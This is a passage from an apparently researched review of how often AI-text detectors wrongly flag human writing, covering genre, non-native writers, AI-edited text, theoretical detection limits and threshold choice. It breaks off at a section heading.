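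To measure false positives, researchers need texts that people certainly wrote. They usually use text published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because such text is very unlikely to come from a language model.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses this control on a large scale, with 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots in the web archive Common Crawl. Of those snapshots, 30 date from before January 2022. The researchers tested Binoculars and Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in an English benchmark, then ran both detectors on the pages from before 2022.

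| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Neither detector was better everywhere. Binoculars did worse on short pages, while Open Pangram did worse on long ones. Bilingual pages were about a quarter of those that the researchers scored with the English thresholds, but they produced two thirds of Open Pangram's false alarms. The weighted average shows their effect:

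0.755 × 4.5% + 0.245 × 28.5% ≈ 10.4%

Testing only English pages would have given an estimate less than half that rate. A page in one language can also be labelled bilingual because its menus or footer are in another, so many of these pages may contain little continuous English prose, the kind of text used to set the threshold.

Open Pangram's errors clustered by website, so it could flag most of one site's pages and none of a similar site's. This supports using separate thresholds for different kinds of page. Clustering also makes small tests less informative, because 100 pages that share a template are closer to one independent observation than to 100.

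The two detectors mostly flagged different pages. Both flagged the same 5,278 of the 1.77 million old pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance if their errors were unrelated. The overlap should have been larger if many of the flagged pages really were machine-written. Each detector therefore seems to have its own triggers, and there is no sign of a common set of human-written pages that both tend to misclassify.

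Some web text from before 2022 came from earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The study counts any flag on this text as a false alarm, which makes the measured rates slightly too high. As a check, the researchers ran the commercial Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

This is strong evidence that people wrote the pages, and it suggests that Pangram 4 makes far fewer false alarms than the related free detector. But the test may understate Pangram 4's false alarm rate. If the company still searches text from 2021 or earlier for hard negatives, Pangram 4 may have trained on some of these pages or on others from the same sites.

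A larger weakness of the control is that it cannot show how detectors score today's human writing, which language models may have changed. Kirichenko left recent human writing out of the Russian collection because there was no way to prove its origin.

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) report that the commercial detector Plagramme flagged 4 of 100 abstracts of Czech university theses from 2020 and 2021, and 11 of 100 from 2023 to 2025. They suggest that the higher figure may reflect real use of AI. It could equally mean that students now write more like a model, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

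To handle this uncertainty, the web study uses a statistical model in which each detector's false-positive rate can change once after the control period, but large changes are unlikely. If the rate started at 4.5%, a change of one standard deviation under this assumption would bring it to about 2.8% or 7.2%. No later pages known to be human-written are available to check which figure is closer to the true rate.

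Researchers can instead recruit people to write without AI, but such collections are small. AITDNA, one of the benchmarks in the web study, has 95 such texts. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Genre and formatting

Small trained detectors wrongly flag many human texts in unfamiliar genres, in Czech as in English. Al Ali and colleagues trained two Czech classifiers on newspapers, magazines and books, and on GPT-4o imitations of them. A simple word-frequency classifier flagged 1.0% of human texts in these genres but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. A fine-tuned language model flagged 0.3% and 66%. Commercial detectors also do worse on some genres, but their false positive rates are usually much lower. Originality.ai, for example, wrongly flagged about 10% of human fiction in Epoch AI's test.

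Genre might matter because a strict brief, an editor's rules or a website's template narrows a writer's choices, which may make human text more regular and so more like a model's. Kirichenko studied this using 803 Russian texts that people published before 2022 and 1,079 texts from four current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Kirichenko trained a classifier on 22 features of style and formatting, then ran 18 tests that each left a group of texts, such as those from one genre or one generator, out of the training data.

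The median false-positive rate was 3.8%. The highest was 31%, in the test that left SEO texts (template-based web articles written to rank well in search engines) out of the training data. The test's design explains much of that rate, because Kirichenko never trained the classifier on human science, news or translations, so without the SEO texts its only examples of human writing were free-form prose. It then flagged 38% of the human SEO texts and 52% of the human scientific texts.

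The 31% figure depends on how the classifier was fitted as well as on the genre. An earlier run with the same texts and features gave a rate of about 8% on this test. A flaw in the validation procedure had led to a setting that kept the classifier from relying heavily on any one feature, and correcting the flaw raised the rate to 31%.

Scientific writing had the highest median false-alarm rate of any genre, at 6.6%, compared with 3.4% for translations and 1.3% for news. Its formal register does not clearly explain this. Free-form prose, the least regulated genre, had a rate of 6.4%, although that figure comes from only two tests, and news had the lowest rate despite its strict editorial rules. The study cannot separate register from genre because the formal texts and the scientific texts were the same texts.

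Errors in text extraction, rather than the writing itself, caused some false alarms. In an early version of the collection, these errors repeated sentences in some articles from the news site Lenta. The classifier flagged all 28 damaged articles and none of the other 32. A poor file converter could cause the same problem for someone whose work is run through a detector.

To see what a detector relies on, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, used a method called SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features that went into it:

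prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the average prediction over a reference set of texts, and each other φ is one feature's share of the difference from that average. To calculate a share, the method adds the features one at a time, records how much the prediction changes when it adds that feature, and averages these changes over every possible order. In an invented example, the average score is 0.50 and an essay scores 0.80. Its length might account for +0.20 of the difference, its narrow vocabulary for +0.15 and its punctuation for −0.05.

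Pudasaini and colleagues started with 38 features, including vocabulary diversity, readability and counts of words and paragraphs, and selected 30. Their classifiers reached an F1 of 0.97 on the PAN CLEF benchmark and 0.80 on COLING, but did much worse on genres and generators outside their training data. The most influential features, as measured by SHAP, differed markedly between the two benchmarks.

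Differences between the human texts help explain this. Those in PAN CLEF are mostly fiction or writing by people who were deliberately disguising their style, while those in COLING come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and WikiHow. PAN CLEF texts are also longer. A classifier can learn a feature that distinguishes a model's imitations of novels from real ones, then wrongly flag ordinary instructions written by people because they often share that feature. Pudasaini and colleagues found that the features most useful within a benchmark were also the most sensitive to genre, formatting and length.

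SHAP describes how a classifier uses its features but doesn't prove that any one of them caused the failure. When two features are correlated, as word and sentence counts are, how SHAP divides credit between them is partly arbitrary. These classifiers were also simple and used hand-picked features, so larger detectors may rely on more stable features.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unequal false alarms concerns people who write in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false-positive rate was 61.3% on the TOEFL essays and 5.1% on the American ones. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 19.8% of the TOEFL essays.

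Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity. People with a limited vocabulary in a language tend to choose common words, which are easy for a model to predict, so their writing has lower perplexity. The essays that every detector flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, also reports that detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT gave them richer, more native-sounding vocabulary, and flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary.

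The vocabulary experiment supports the explanation better than the original comparison does. The exam candidates in China and the American 13-year-olds in that comparison differed in age as well as first language, and they wrote on different topics for different tasks. Any of these differences could affect a detector's score. The detectors tested date from 2023.

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, replied that in its own data a significant gap appeared only in texts below its 300-word minimum. This is a company's account of its own product, but if it is right, a university could avoid much of the problem by refusing to score very short texts.

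Other favourable results come from studies that did not test for a gap. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a study of 160 genuine student assignments that produced no false alarms. If, for example, 16 of those assignments were by students writing in a second language, the result would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 17% for that group.

#### Retesting the claim

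Al Ali and colleagues ran the two original sets of English essays through Plagramme, which flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is well below the 2023 average, and below the 48% that the best detector in the original study flagged, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme wasn't one of the seven original detectors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much any given product has improved.

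Predictability, the usual explanation for false alarms, doesn't seem to explain Plagramme's. The TOEFL essays were more predictable than the American ones, with an average surprise per token of 2.50 compared with 2.99. But Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with predictability (between 0 and 0.04), so something else about the essays must have triggered it.

In Czech, by contrast, learners' essays were less predictable than native speakers'. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 essays by learners who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' essays had an average surprise of 3.48, compared with 3.19 for the schoolchildren's. A limited vocabulary makes text easier to predict, but grammatical and spelling mistakes make it harder. Czech has many word endings to get wrong, so the mistakes probably had the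 larger effect.

In samples of 100 essays each, Plagramme flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native speakers'. The word-frequency classifier flagged 8.7% and 6.2%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there was also no significant difference in smaller samples of 29 essays from advanced learners and older native-speaking pupils.

The fine-tuned Czech classifier at first appeared strongly biased against learners, flagging 48% of their essays and 28% of the native speakers'. Al Ali and colleagues then noticed that the native speakers' files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced these characters, the rate for native speakers rose to 58%, higher than the learners' rate, so the apparent bias had come from how the files had been prepared. After they retrained the classifier on texts with random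 characters and spacing added, it flagged 33% of the learners' essays and 38% of the native speakers'.

#### Editing the same manuscript

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares 135,389 documents by non-native English writers with versions edited by native speakers. The author and content stay the same while the English changes, which avoids comparing different groups of writers. The documents come from Wordvice, a company that edits papers and application essays and employs one of the three researchers. The table shows false-positive rates for some of the 13 detectors tested, on documents from 2018 to 2022.

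| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Native-speaker editing more than halved the false-alarm rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which measure predictability. This suggests that non-native wording is not a general cause of false alarms, since editing should then have lowered the rate for every detector. Editors correct mistakes, which makes sentences easier to predict. This agrees with the Czech results. It is also compatible with the experiment in which Liang and colleagues told ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, which could make an essay harder to predict.

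Heavier editing generally changed scores more, but the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes. Park and colleagues suggest that editing affects several properties of a text at once, including vocabulary and sentence structure.

The absolute rates are less informative than the changes. Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's output to a 0–1 range and used a threshold of 0.5 for all. Log-rank's 100% rate probably means that 0.5 was a poor threshold for that detector. Binoculars' near-zero rate does not make it a good choice for academic work either. The study included no texts known to be machine-generated, so it could not measure recall, and David had found that Binoculars caught almost none of GPT-4o's academic writing at a 1% false-positive rate.

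The study also had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show whether non-native authors face more false alarms. It does show that the direction of the effect depends on the detector, so a university can't assume that a result for one product applies to another. This matters because a false alarm can start a misconduct case.

Evidence of a gap in English continues to appear. Kirichenko cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which learners' essays were more often labelled machine-generated across 16 systems. Neither Al Ali and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested Pangram or a frontier model, although those had the lowest false-positive rates in other recent tests. A detector with a low overall rate could still wrongly flag many non-native writers if the test included too few of their texts.

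Concerns about neurodivergent writers have rested on much less data. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes as anecdotal the earlier evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. It also notes that earlier claims about autistic writing included no finding comparable to the low perplexity reported for non-native English.

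## Short passages and text written partly by people and partly by AI

Most of the tests so far used texts of a few hundred words written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. A shorter text gives a detector less evidence, and when a person and a model each wrote part of a text, the correct classification isn't obvious.

### A limit on what one text can show

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on the AUROC of any possible detector. It depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which also set the minimum error in Schnell's idealised case. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event E:

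TV = max over E of |P_human(E) − P_machine(E)|

An event can be any property of a text. If 23% of a model's stories and 1% of people's contain the word "tapestry", for example, TV is at least 0.22. Being flagged by a given detector is also an event, so recall can never exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV:

recall ≤ FPR + TV

Recall also can't exceed 1. The area under this highest possible curve gives the limit:

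AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing, and recall at a 1% FPR is at most 11%. With a TV of 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875, and recall at the same FPR is at most 51%.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection will get harder because better models imitate human text more closely, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) between the two. They tested this with an artificial language of three-token texts, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared human web text with text from four sizes of GPT-2, sorting all tokens into five broad groups to make the estimate feasible, and TV again fell as the models grew.

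Both tests used models trained only to predict text. Reinhart and colleagues' findings about post-training and model size make it doubtful that TV has fallen steadily as assistants have improved.

The inequality also gives a minimum for TV, which is recall minus FPR. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon had 97% recall with almost no false alarms, so the TV between the human and machine texts must be roughly 0.97 or more, which allows almost perfect detection. The limit on detection matters more for single sentences, close imitations and lightly edited human text, where the two sources overlap more.

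### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with, such as all the posts from one social media account. Suppose there are n independent samples, all from the same source. For large n, the TV between the two kinds of collection is roughly

TV_n ≈ 1 − exp(−n × I)

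where I, the Chernoff information, measures how different the sources are. As long as they differ at all, TV_n approaches 1 and the limit on AUROC rises with it. In their result, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV between single samples quadruples the amount of text required.

As an invented example, suppose that a certain construction appears in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of people's, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The TV for one sentence is 0.1. A detector that counts the construction would perform approximately as follows:

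| Sentences | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

Real texts differ in many ways at once, so real detectors need far fewer sentences. Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The generators in their experiments are old, but the benefit of more text shouldn't depend on the generator.

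The theory is less helpful for a single essay. An essay's sentences share a topic and an author, so they aren't independent, and a second version of the result shows that dependence increases the number of sentences needed. The theory also describes the best possible detector, and real detectors may perform much worse.

Even many essays by one person are not independent samples of human writing, because they share a style. If a student's style triggers a detector once, it may do so every time. Ten flagged essays would then look like overwhelming evidence of AI use, when the detector had made the same mistake ten times.

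Some real detectors, such as MELD, also make more false alarms on short texts.

### Why a yes-or-no label breaks down

The theory assumes that all the text comes from one source, but a lot of AI use mixes human and AI writing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it.

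Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, every word has a single author and a detector can look for the boundary. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, each sentence combines the person's ideas with the model's wording, so there is no boundary to find and labelling each word "human" or "AI" would be arbitrary.

A detector with only two labels has to put the paraphrase in one of them. A university that bans all AI use would want it flagged, while one that permits help with wording would not. Adding a "mixed" label doesn't fully solve this. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) uses four classes, partly because rules may distinguish between human text that a model has polished and machine text that someone has disguised as human.

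AI-edited text differs from human text in different ways than fully generated text does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human and machine texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones. Machine texts had a more varied vocabulary and more even word use than human texts. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and made word use less even. It most clearly affected lexical density, the share of words that carry content, but this measure hardly helped to identify fully generated text.

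Simple classifiers based on 14 style features distinguished human from generated text with over 90% accuracy in most settings, but were much worse at distinguishing human text from text edited by AI. Neural detectors trained to recognise editing did better at that task. A detector trained only on fully generated text may therefore rely on features that are poor indicators of AI editing.

### Estimating the extent of editing

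EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built, estimates how much a model changed a text. Training works as follows:

1. **Edit.** A model edits a human text from before ChatGPT, following one of 303 instructions such as "Make this more formal". The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.
2. **Compare.** Another model turns the original and the edited version into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists.
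3. **Rescale.** The training target is 0 if d is at most 0.03 and 1 if d is at least 0.15. In between, it is (d − 0.03) / 0.12, so a distance of 0.09 gives a target of 0.5.
4. **Predict.** EditLens learns to estimate the target from the edited text alone, since a teacher or editor rarely has the original.

With the lower cut-off, tiny changes such as an added comma do not count as AI editing. The upper cut-off is the value that best separated the most heavily edited texts from fully generated ones.

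To check the distance measure, Thai and colleagues asked three people with extensive experience of AI text which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Agreement among the three people and the measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An alternative measure, based on how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original, did about as well.

A measure of distance in meaning can still miss heavy changes in style. The similarity scores above 0.95 in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* would give a target below 0.17 on the EditLens scale, even where much of the style had become the model's. This comparison is rough because the two studies may not measure similarity in the same way.

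The best version of EditLens is a fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter language model, Mistral Small. It estimates the probability that a text belongs in each of four bands, from least to most edited, and combines them into a score:

score = Σ p_j × m_j

where p_j is the probability of band j and m_j is the band's midpoint. Thai and colleagues then used two thresholds to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The table compares EditLens with other detectors on this task, with F1 for the edited texts in the last column.

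| Detector | Accuracy | F1 on edited text |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| GPTZero | 74.7% | 50.9% |
| Pangram | 73.0% | 43.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| Binoculars | 48.5% | 37.4% |

Pangram's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which left little room for an intermediate class. EditLens scores rose with the amount of polishing and seem to reflect AI involvement rather than editing in general. One AI edit raised the average score by 0.38 for human texts but lowered it by 0.05 for machine texts, and when human experts edited machine texts, the score fell for 89% of them. On texts edited with the writing assistant Grammarly, the instruction "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while requests for a summary or more detail produced the highest.

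Three of the four researchers worked at Pangram Labs, and the test texts resembled the training data. The average F1 across the three classes fell from 90.4% to 86.6% on an unfamiliar genre, email, and to 85.0% on text from an unfamiliar model, Llama 3.3. Thai and colleagues chose the thresholds to give a good F1, not a low false-positive rate. EditLens was 94% accurate at telling human text from text with any AI involvement, but a school can't work out from that figure alone how many honest students EditLens would flag.

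*SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector, reports that the scores of two smaller EditLens models have rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.56 with the amount of editing. Correlations this size are useful for comparing groups of texts but leave a lot of uncertainty about any one text.

A single score also can't show where the editing took place. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and divides the total into scope (how much of the text the model edited) and intensity (how strongly it edited those parts):

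overall editing = scope × intensity

If a score multiplies the share of an essay that a model changed by the degree of change, completely rewriting a fifth of the essay would give 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Lightly polishing the whole essay could give 1 × 0.2, also 0.2. A teacher might well object to the first and accept the second.

### Conflicting results on light editing

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested how commercial detectors classify edited text. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They used Gemini 3 Flash to produce three versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite based on the abstract and the full article, and a new abstract written from the article. The table shows how many texts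 Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Rewrite of abstract alone | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| Rewrite using the article | 80% | 45% | 82% | 51% |
| New abstract | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals, so their false-positive rates on such text are probably below about 1%. The flags on recent originals may be false positives or reflect real AI use. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Since it flagged no older abstracts in either field, the subject alone can't explain the difference.

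Karr and colleagues use the rewrite of the abstract alone to represent permitted editing, and conclude that honest authors face a high risk of sanctions. The detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the model-written versions after a commercial service had reworked them to avoid detection. An author who openly uses AI for polishing could therefore be more likely to face sanctions than one who hides their use of AI.

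A stricter threshold doesn't help much. With its threshold raised from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram still flagged 80% of these recent rewrites, down from 85%, because most scores are near 0 or 1.

The organisers of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-5.5 edit 100-word passages from ten papers published in 2022 in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages with edits that their policy permits, such as proofreading and light copy-editing.

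The models' different instructions probably explain most of the conflict. The organisers limited GPT-5.5 to spelling, punctuation, grammar and citation format for proofreading, and to local improvements for light copy-editing. Karr and colleagues told Gemini to rewrite the abstract to "sound better and more human-like", and to make at least some changes. They acknowledge that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to correcting grammar. The organisers classed heavy copy-editing as "borderline permissible", and it isn't clear whether their finding of no flags covers it.

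Sample size matters too, but it can't explain the whole gap. Zero flags in ten passages is consistent with a true flag rate of up to about 26%, so the test doesn't establish that proofreading is safe. But if the true rate were 64%, the chance of no flags in ten independent passages would be less than one in 20,000.

Length probably also contributed. The abstracts and rewrites averaged about 180 words, and the organisers found that Pangram detected less machine text when it scored smaller pieces. The organisers also used a later version of Pangram, a different editing model and a threshold of 0.75. The threshold is unlikely to have mattered much, because the flag rate changed little between 0.4 and 0.6.

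The two results are therefore compatible, because Pangram may ignore corrected commas and still flag most abstracts that a model has reworded. The 64% is recall if an institution bans AI rewording, or the share of permitted work that the detector wrongly flags if the institution allows it.

### The cost of counting "mixed" verdicts

A "mixed" verdict, between "human" and "AI", can produce many more false alarms. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States. Applicants each submitted at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. The essays from 2020 to 2022 serve as a control because the last deadline in that period was one day after ChatGPT's release.

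The table shows false alarms for 2022, which had the highest rates of the three years. For GPTZero it counts only high-confidence verdicts.

| Verdicts counted | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" only | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 2.8% | 11.9% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts raised the share of applicants whom Pangram wrongly flagged from one in 200 to nearly one in eight. The rate per applicant is higher than the rate per essay because each extra essay is another chance for a false alarm. If errors on five essays were independent, a 2.8% rate per essay would give

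1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵ ≈ 13%

which is close to the observed 11.9%.

Ignoring "mixed" verdicts can mean missing violations, because the programme banned all use of generative AI from 2023. In 2025, Pangram classified 23.2% of essays as "AI" and another 11.3% as "mixed". Many of the "mixed" verdicts were probably correct, but if the 2022 error rates still applied, up to about a quarter of them could have been false alarms, compared with fewer than 1% of the "AI" verdicts. Isley and colleagues counted only "AI" verdicts in their main analysis, and for GPTZero only high-confidence ones.

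By that strict standard, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one AI-written essay. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. Different error rates don't seem to explain this gap, since Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false alarms were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

File preparation affected the results here as well. Removing headers, essay questions and formatting marks changed the classification of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

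The admissions office did not use a detector, yet applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to get in. After adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimated that each such essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points in 2023 and 2024. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of this difference. In a separate experiment, five admissions officers judged whether essays were AI-written, and their ratings predicted GPTZero's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.70. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after adjustment for writing quality.

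## Choosing the threshold

Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags has the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold. The detector catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more people, so someone has to decide whether the extra detections justify the extra false positives. One approach is to weight each kind of error by its seriousness and minimise the weighted total. Another is to set a maximum acceptable false-positive rate and catch as much machine text as possible within that limit.

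### Minimising the total cost

Suppose that a text with a given score has probability p of being machine-written. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Flagging the text has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, since the flag does harm only if a person wrote the text. Leaving it alone has an average cost of p × C_M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > C_FA / C_M

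If a school thinks a false accusation is 20 times as bad as missing a machine-written essay, it should flag an essay only when the odds that it is machine-written are above 20 to 1, which is a probability above about 95%. The same rule works for flagging harmful requests.

The rule needs a real probability, so an instructor can't simply compare the "98% AI-generated" of Schnell's example with 95%. The odds also depend on the base rate r:

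odds = r / (1 − r) × P(s | machine) / P(s | human)

where s is the score. If 10% of essays are machine-written, odds of 20 to 1 require a score that is 180 times as common among machine texts as among human ones. If half of them are, 20 times is enough. So the threshold that minimises cost rises as machine text becomes rarer.

The odds that a text with a particular score is machine-generated can be much lower than the detector's precision suggests, because precision averages over all flagged texts, including those with extreme scores. A detector could have 95% precision even though a text that barely reaches the threshold is as likely to be human-written as not.

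### Capping the false-positive rate

Few schools could say how many missed essays are as bad as one false accusation, and they rarely know the base rate. A cap on the false-positive rate avoids both questions. The school picks a limit α and then solves

maximise recall(τ) subject to FPR(τ) ≤ α

A cap on the false positive rate still implies a judgement about how bad a false accusation is compared with a miss. Suppose that tightening the cap from 1% to 0.5% would lower recall from 95% to 93%. Among 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are machine-written, the tighter cap prevents 45 false accusations and adds 20 misses, so it is worthwhile if a false accusation is at least 0.44 times as bad as a miss. If half the essays are machine-written, it prevents 25 false accusations and adds 100 misses, so a false accusation would have to be at least four times as bad. A school that keeps the same cap while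 AI use spreads is changing how it weighs the two errors, probably without noticing.

### The Chicago audit

Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, used caps to compare detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set. The detectors were Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an open-source classifier based on RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2's output.

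Before applying any cap, Jabarian and Imas found the threshold for each detector and genre that maximised recall minus FPR (Youden's J). This threshold is best if half the texts are machine-written and a miss is as bad as a false accusation. If only 10% of texts were machine-written, it would be best only if a miss were nine times as bad as a false accusation.

The table gives the false-positive rate and then the miss rate, averaged over the four generators, at these thresholds. The last column has Pangram's threshold.

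| Genre | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | Pangram's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.3% | 0.8% / 0.8% | 0.0021 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 0.4% | 0.0077 |
| Blogs | 0.5% / 2.4% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.1273 |
| News | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.2362 |
| Résumés | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.9994 |
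| Novels | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.0000 |

The RoBERTa classifier was far worse, with false-positive rates between 31% and 78%.

Pangram's best threshold ranged from about 0.002 to 1, but many different thresholds give nearly the same verdicts because its scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, as *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also found. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of machine text, depending on the generator.

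Originality.ai depended much more on the choice of threshold. It missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages at a threshold of 0.5, but at most 4.4% in any genre when each genre had its own threshold. It gave many of Claude's novel excerpts low scores, and its best threshold for novels was only 0.0032.

For the comparison with capped false-positive rates, Jabarian and Imas chose thresholds to keep the rate across all genres at or near the cap. The ranges below cover the four generators.

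| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's apparent drop from excellent to useless between the two columns is due to about four human passages. It flagged 0.71% of the 1,992 human passages, or about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, while a 0.5% cap allows about ten. It could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing at all. Fourteen false alarms are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.2%, so GPTZero might well meet the cap on another sample.

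Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds using the same passages they used to measure the errors. Their results therefore show how well each detector can do when the user already knows which passages are machine-generated. A school wouldn't know this, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

They suggest that schools use a strict cap, partly so that light AI editing goes unflagged. Karr and colleagues' results suggest that a strict cap would do little to stop Pangram from flagging reworded text.

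### How many human texts a claim needs

The rule of three for tests with no false alarms follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is q, the chance that a detector flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This gives the bounds of 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.03% for the 9,687 English documents of Desai and colleagues. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which looks for AI-generated pages among the sources that AI search engines cite, reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, but the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Each of the four genres had only 50 texts, so the rate for any one genre could be as high as about 6%.

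The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one false alarm and 6.3/n with two. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 human texts with no false alarms, 4,700 with one or 6,300 with two. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their sample was too small to test it, because one false alarm among 1,992 passages would be a rate of 0.05%.

### Conformal calibration

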